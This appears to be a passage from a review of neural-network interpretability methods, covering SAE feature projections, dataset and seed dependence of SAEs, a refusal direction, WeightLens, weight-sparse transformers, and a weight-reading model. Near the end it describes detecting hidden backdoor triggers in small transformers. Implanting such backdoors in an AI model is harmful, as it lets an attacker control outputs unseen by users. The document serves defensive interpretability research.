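Liu and Deng ablated features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 100 token-coherent features in each of 16 layers. In the text that activated each feature most, they set the feature to zero at the position of highest activation and measured the change in the score of its top token. For each feature, they looked for a control feature in the same layer that had failed all three tests, was active at the same position, and had a decoder direction whose length was within 5% of the original feature's. They found controls for 51 to 99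 of the 100 features in each layer.

Removing the token-coherent feature had a larger effect than removing its control in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the token-coherent features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. The effect was largest near the end of Gemma, where few layers remain to alter or undo it.

The controls make the gap look larger than it would be in a fair comparison. An ablation removes the decoder direction multiplied by the activation, but Liu and Deng matched only the direction's length. They tested each token-coherent feature at its peak activation, whereas the control only had to be active. They also measured the effect on the token-coherent feature's own top token, which has no particular connection to the control. Token-coherent features also had a much larger effect on the whole next-token distribution,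 so the choice of token can't explain the entire gap, but that comparison didn't match activations either.

The reported changes are absolute values, so they don't confirm that removing a feature made its token less likely. A better test would match the activations and count how often the token's score falls. Still, median effects at least ten times as large in every layer would be surprising if the projections were unrelated to the output.

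These ablations required texts from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. They tested only the decoder projections, because setting a feature to zero shows what it does when active but not which tokens activate it. The only evidence for the encoder projections is therefore the judge's assessment.

### Features that direct attention

A feature may affect the output without promoting any recognizable set of tokens, by changing what the next layer attends to. An attention head compares a query from one token with a key from another. Liu and Deng multiply feature i's decoder direction by the head's query matrix to get qᵢ, and feature j's by its key matrix to get kⱼ. The score

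sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d,

where d is the number of dimensions in the head, estimates how strongly a token with feature i attends to a token with feature j.

They then convert the scores into shares of attention, as if every feature in the SAE were a token. A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to just ten features. It is a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features are query specialists and 6% are key hubs. In Llama, the figures are 10% and 0.9%.

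This simulation is very different from how the models normally run. A real token has many active features at once, and it competes with the other tokens in the text rather than with thousands of isolated features. Both models also rotate queries and keys according to the tokens' positions, which the formula leaves out. Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's larger SAEs account for some of its lower numbers, because each feature has more competitors and one concept may be split among several features.

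The results still reflect properties of the models. In Gemma, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, which matches the model's alternation between attending to nearby tokens and attending to the full text. Llama, which doesn't alternate, shows no such pattern. In 93–100% of pairs, ablating a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention more than ablating a control did. For key hubs, the figure was 88–98%. The controls were again not matched for activation.

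None of this names a feature. An attention score identifies the heads and other features that a feature interacts with, but those features may be unnamed too. With the standard cutoffs, about three quarters of Gemma's features fail at least one coherence test, and Liu and Deng don't describe them in words. Some of them may have no simple meaning, and others may represent something that a list of tokens can't express, such as a formal tone or the end of a dangerous request.

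### The text an SAE learns from

Liu and Deng say that their method requires "no datasets or external models", which is true of the projections. But the SAE is itself a second model, trained on activations from a large collection of text, so the features available for naming could depend on that text.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. They trained two SAEs on the same layer with the same settings, each with 32,768 features. One was trained on 400 million tokens from The Pile, and the other on the same number from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The table gives the share of activation variance that each SAE reproduced.

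| SAE trained on | Tested on conversations | Tested on The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The two SAEs were not interchangeable for the concept of refusal, although differences of six or seven points suggest that they nearly are. Kissane and colleagues averaged the model's activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is called the refusal direction because it represents what leads the model to decline a request. When they tried to rebuild this direction from a few features of each SAE, they needed more than 32 features from the SAE trained on The Pile to do better than a single feature from the other.

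The two most important features of the SAE trained on conversations were active on formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request. One of the top features of the SAE trained on The Pile was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in The Pile for an SAE to learn a feature for them.

They also trained SAEs on the base model, from before it became a chatbot. The training text mattered more than the model version for capturing the refusal direction, since an SAE trained on the base model with conversations captured it better than one trained on the chatbot with The Pile.

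The problem probably affects the Gemma results as well. Krzyzanowski first noticed it in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where the refusal direction was also spread over many features. That SAE came from Gemma Scope, the collection that also supplied Liu and Deng's SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. If no single feature represents a concept, projecting features one at a time will not reveal it, and the list of names will not show that it is missing.

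Training on a narrower dataset does not fully solve the problem. One commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guessed that very narrow data would make an SAE split a few concepts into many overly specific features.

### Random seeds and random networks

Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of text and model, so part of the difference could be due to chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Paulo and Belrose, shows that such chance differences can be large. They trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

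Paulo and Belrose observed the same phenomenon in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of SAE. The size of the effect depends on how the SAE keeps most features inactive. Even at the same sparsity, SAEs that penalize total activation were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of the difference Kissane and colleagues found, because both SAEs trained on conversations captured the refusal direction better than the chatbot's SAE trained on The Pile. But a list of named features reflects how one SAE divides up the activations. Another seed might produce many different features from the same model, with equally coherent tokens. Liu and Deng don't compare seeds or training texts. Their depth patterns may well hold across both, since they concern thousands of features at a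 time, but the individual names are less reliable. Repeating the projections on several SAEs would show which features recur and can be trusted.

A feature's name may also reveal little about what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues, and later Korznikov and colleagues, got good explanation scores even from largely random networks or SAEs. Those scores measure how well an explanation predicts activity. Liu and Deng don't test this, so the results don't apply directly to their work.

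A random network would probably do badly on the coherence tests if its token table were random too. A feature that detects "river" would have "river" at the top of its list, followed by tokens whose vectors happened to be nearby. If only the later layers were random, "River" and "rivers" would still be close to "river" in the trained table, so the feature could pass even though the later layers had learned nothing.

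Liu and Deng report no results for random networks or random directions, which would be useful baselines. Geva and colleagues' comparison with random vectors suggests that some apparent patterns arise by chance, and readers can't tell how many from the median cutoffs.

### WeightLens

WeightLens goes beyond the token tables by also using the connections between features in different layers. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, designed it for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. The contribution of a feature in an earlier layer to a later one is

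contribution = a × (d · e),

where a is the earlier feature's activation, d its decoder direction, and e the later feature's encoder direction. Only a depends on the input. If d · e is 1.1 and the earlier feature has an activation of 3, it contributes 3.3.

The method works through the layers in order:

1. Project the feature's encoder and decoder directions onto the vocabulary, and keep tokens with exceptionally high scores.
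2. Find earlier features with exceptionally strong connections to this one, and add their tokens to the candidates.
3. Run the candidates through the model, and keep only the input tokens that activate the feature.
4. Merge different forms of the same word.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues make two assumptions to infer a feature's meaning from the weights. The first is that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. The second is that if the weights strongly support a token that truly characterizes the feature, that token will activate the feature in any context or with none.

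The paper gives reasons to doubt that strong connections are enough. It shows that some don't hold across contexts, and it cites earlier work in which connection strengths averaged over real text often differed substantially from the raw weights. The formula leaves out the attention and normalization between the two features, either of which can change how much of the first feature's signal reaches the second.

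Step 2 may also accept some connections by chance. Its cutoff is three standard deviations above the average. If the strengths followed a normal distribution, about 22 of the 16,384 earlier features in each layer would exceed it even with no real relationship.

Step 3 addresses both problems for input tokens. It uses a forward pass but no collected text, because the candidates come from the model's vocabulary. If no candidate activates a feature, that feature gets no input description. Step 3 doesn't check the tokens that a feature promotes, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn may be noisy.

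WeightLens reportedly matches or exceeds existing methods on features that don't depend on context. CircuitLens, a companion method proposed for context-dependent features, again uses a text collection and a language model that writes explanations. Reading weights alone therefore works best for features that respond to particular words, and the transcoder still had to learn those features from text.

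### Models with few weights

Another approach is to train a language model whose weights are easier to interpret, so that no SAE is needed. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether individual nonzero weights have a describable role.

One method sets a single weight to zero, runs the model on a text collection, and finds the positions where its predictions change most. A language model then reads the passages around them and writes up to 100 short computer programs, each a candidate rule for when the weight matters. One rule might pick out verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

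A good rule should cover the positions where the weight matters and leave out the rest. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's average error from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.01, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions lowers the error to 2.08, they recover 20%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

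The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed. A result is robust if the rule's average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high enough.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
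| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparse training helps. The abstract's figure for the sparse models, 12–31%, matches none of the columns. The robust figures are the safest to use. In Pythia, 12% of weights had a rule that fitted the original text, but almost none had one that held up reliably, so most of those rules described the text sample rather than the weight.

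This method needs no gradients of the explained model, but it needs more data than vocabulary projection. It uses a text collection to find where a weight matters and a language model to describe it. Its rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. The method currently works only for small, specially trained models, whereas an SAE can be added to an existing model.

### Language models that read weights

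A language model can also learn to interpret weights directly. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions such as whether a network has dead neurons. They trained it on about 4,400 small transformers, generated with ten kinds of deliberate but harmless fault. They then tested it on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. Although the model had seen no backdoors in training, it separated networks with the most common type from clean ones with an AUC of 0.93, and its AUC across four types was 0.81. The model needs no inputs to the network it examines, but its answers depend on the collection of networks it was trained on. The examined transformers had only about 2,000 parameters each, and Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the model detects statistical signs of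 a backdoor but does not explain how the backdoor works.

A general-purpose model without such training may rely on memory for what it cannot read from the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools and no class names. Claude correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of animal and vehicle images, but it gave the same answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still grouped related outputs correctly but named them as if they were in the usual order. These results, most of them from single runs of one model, suggest that Claude found real structure in the weights but took the names from datasets it already knew.
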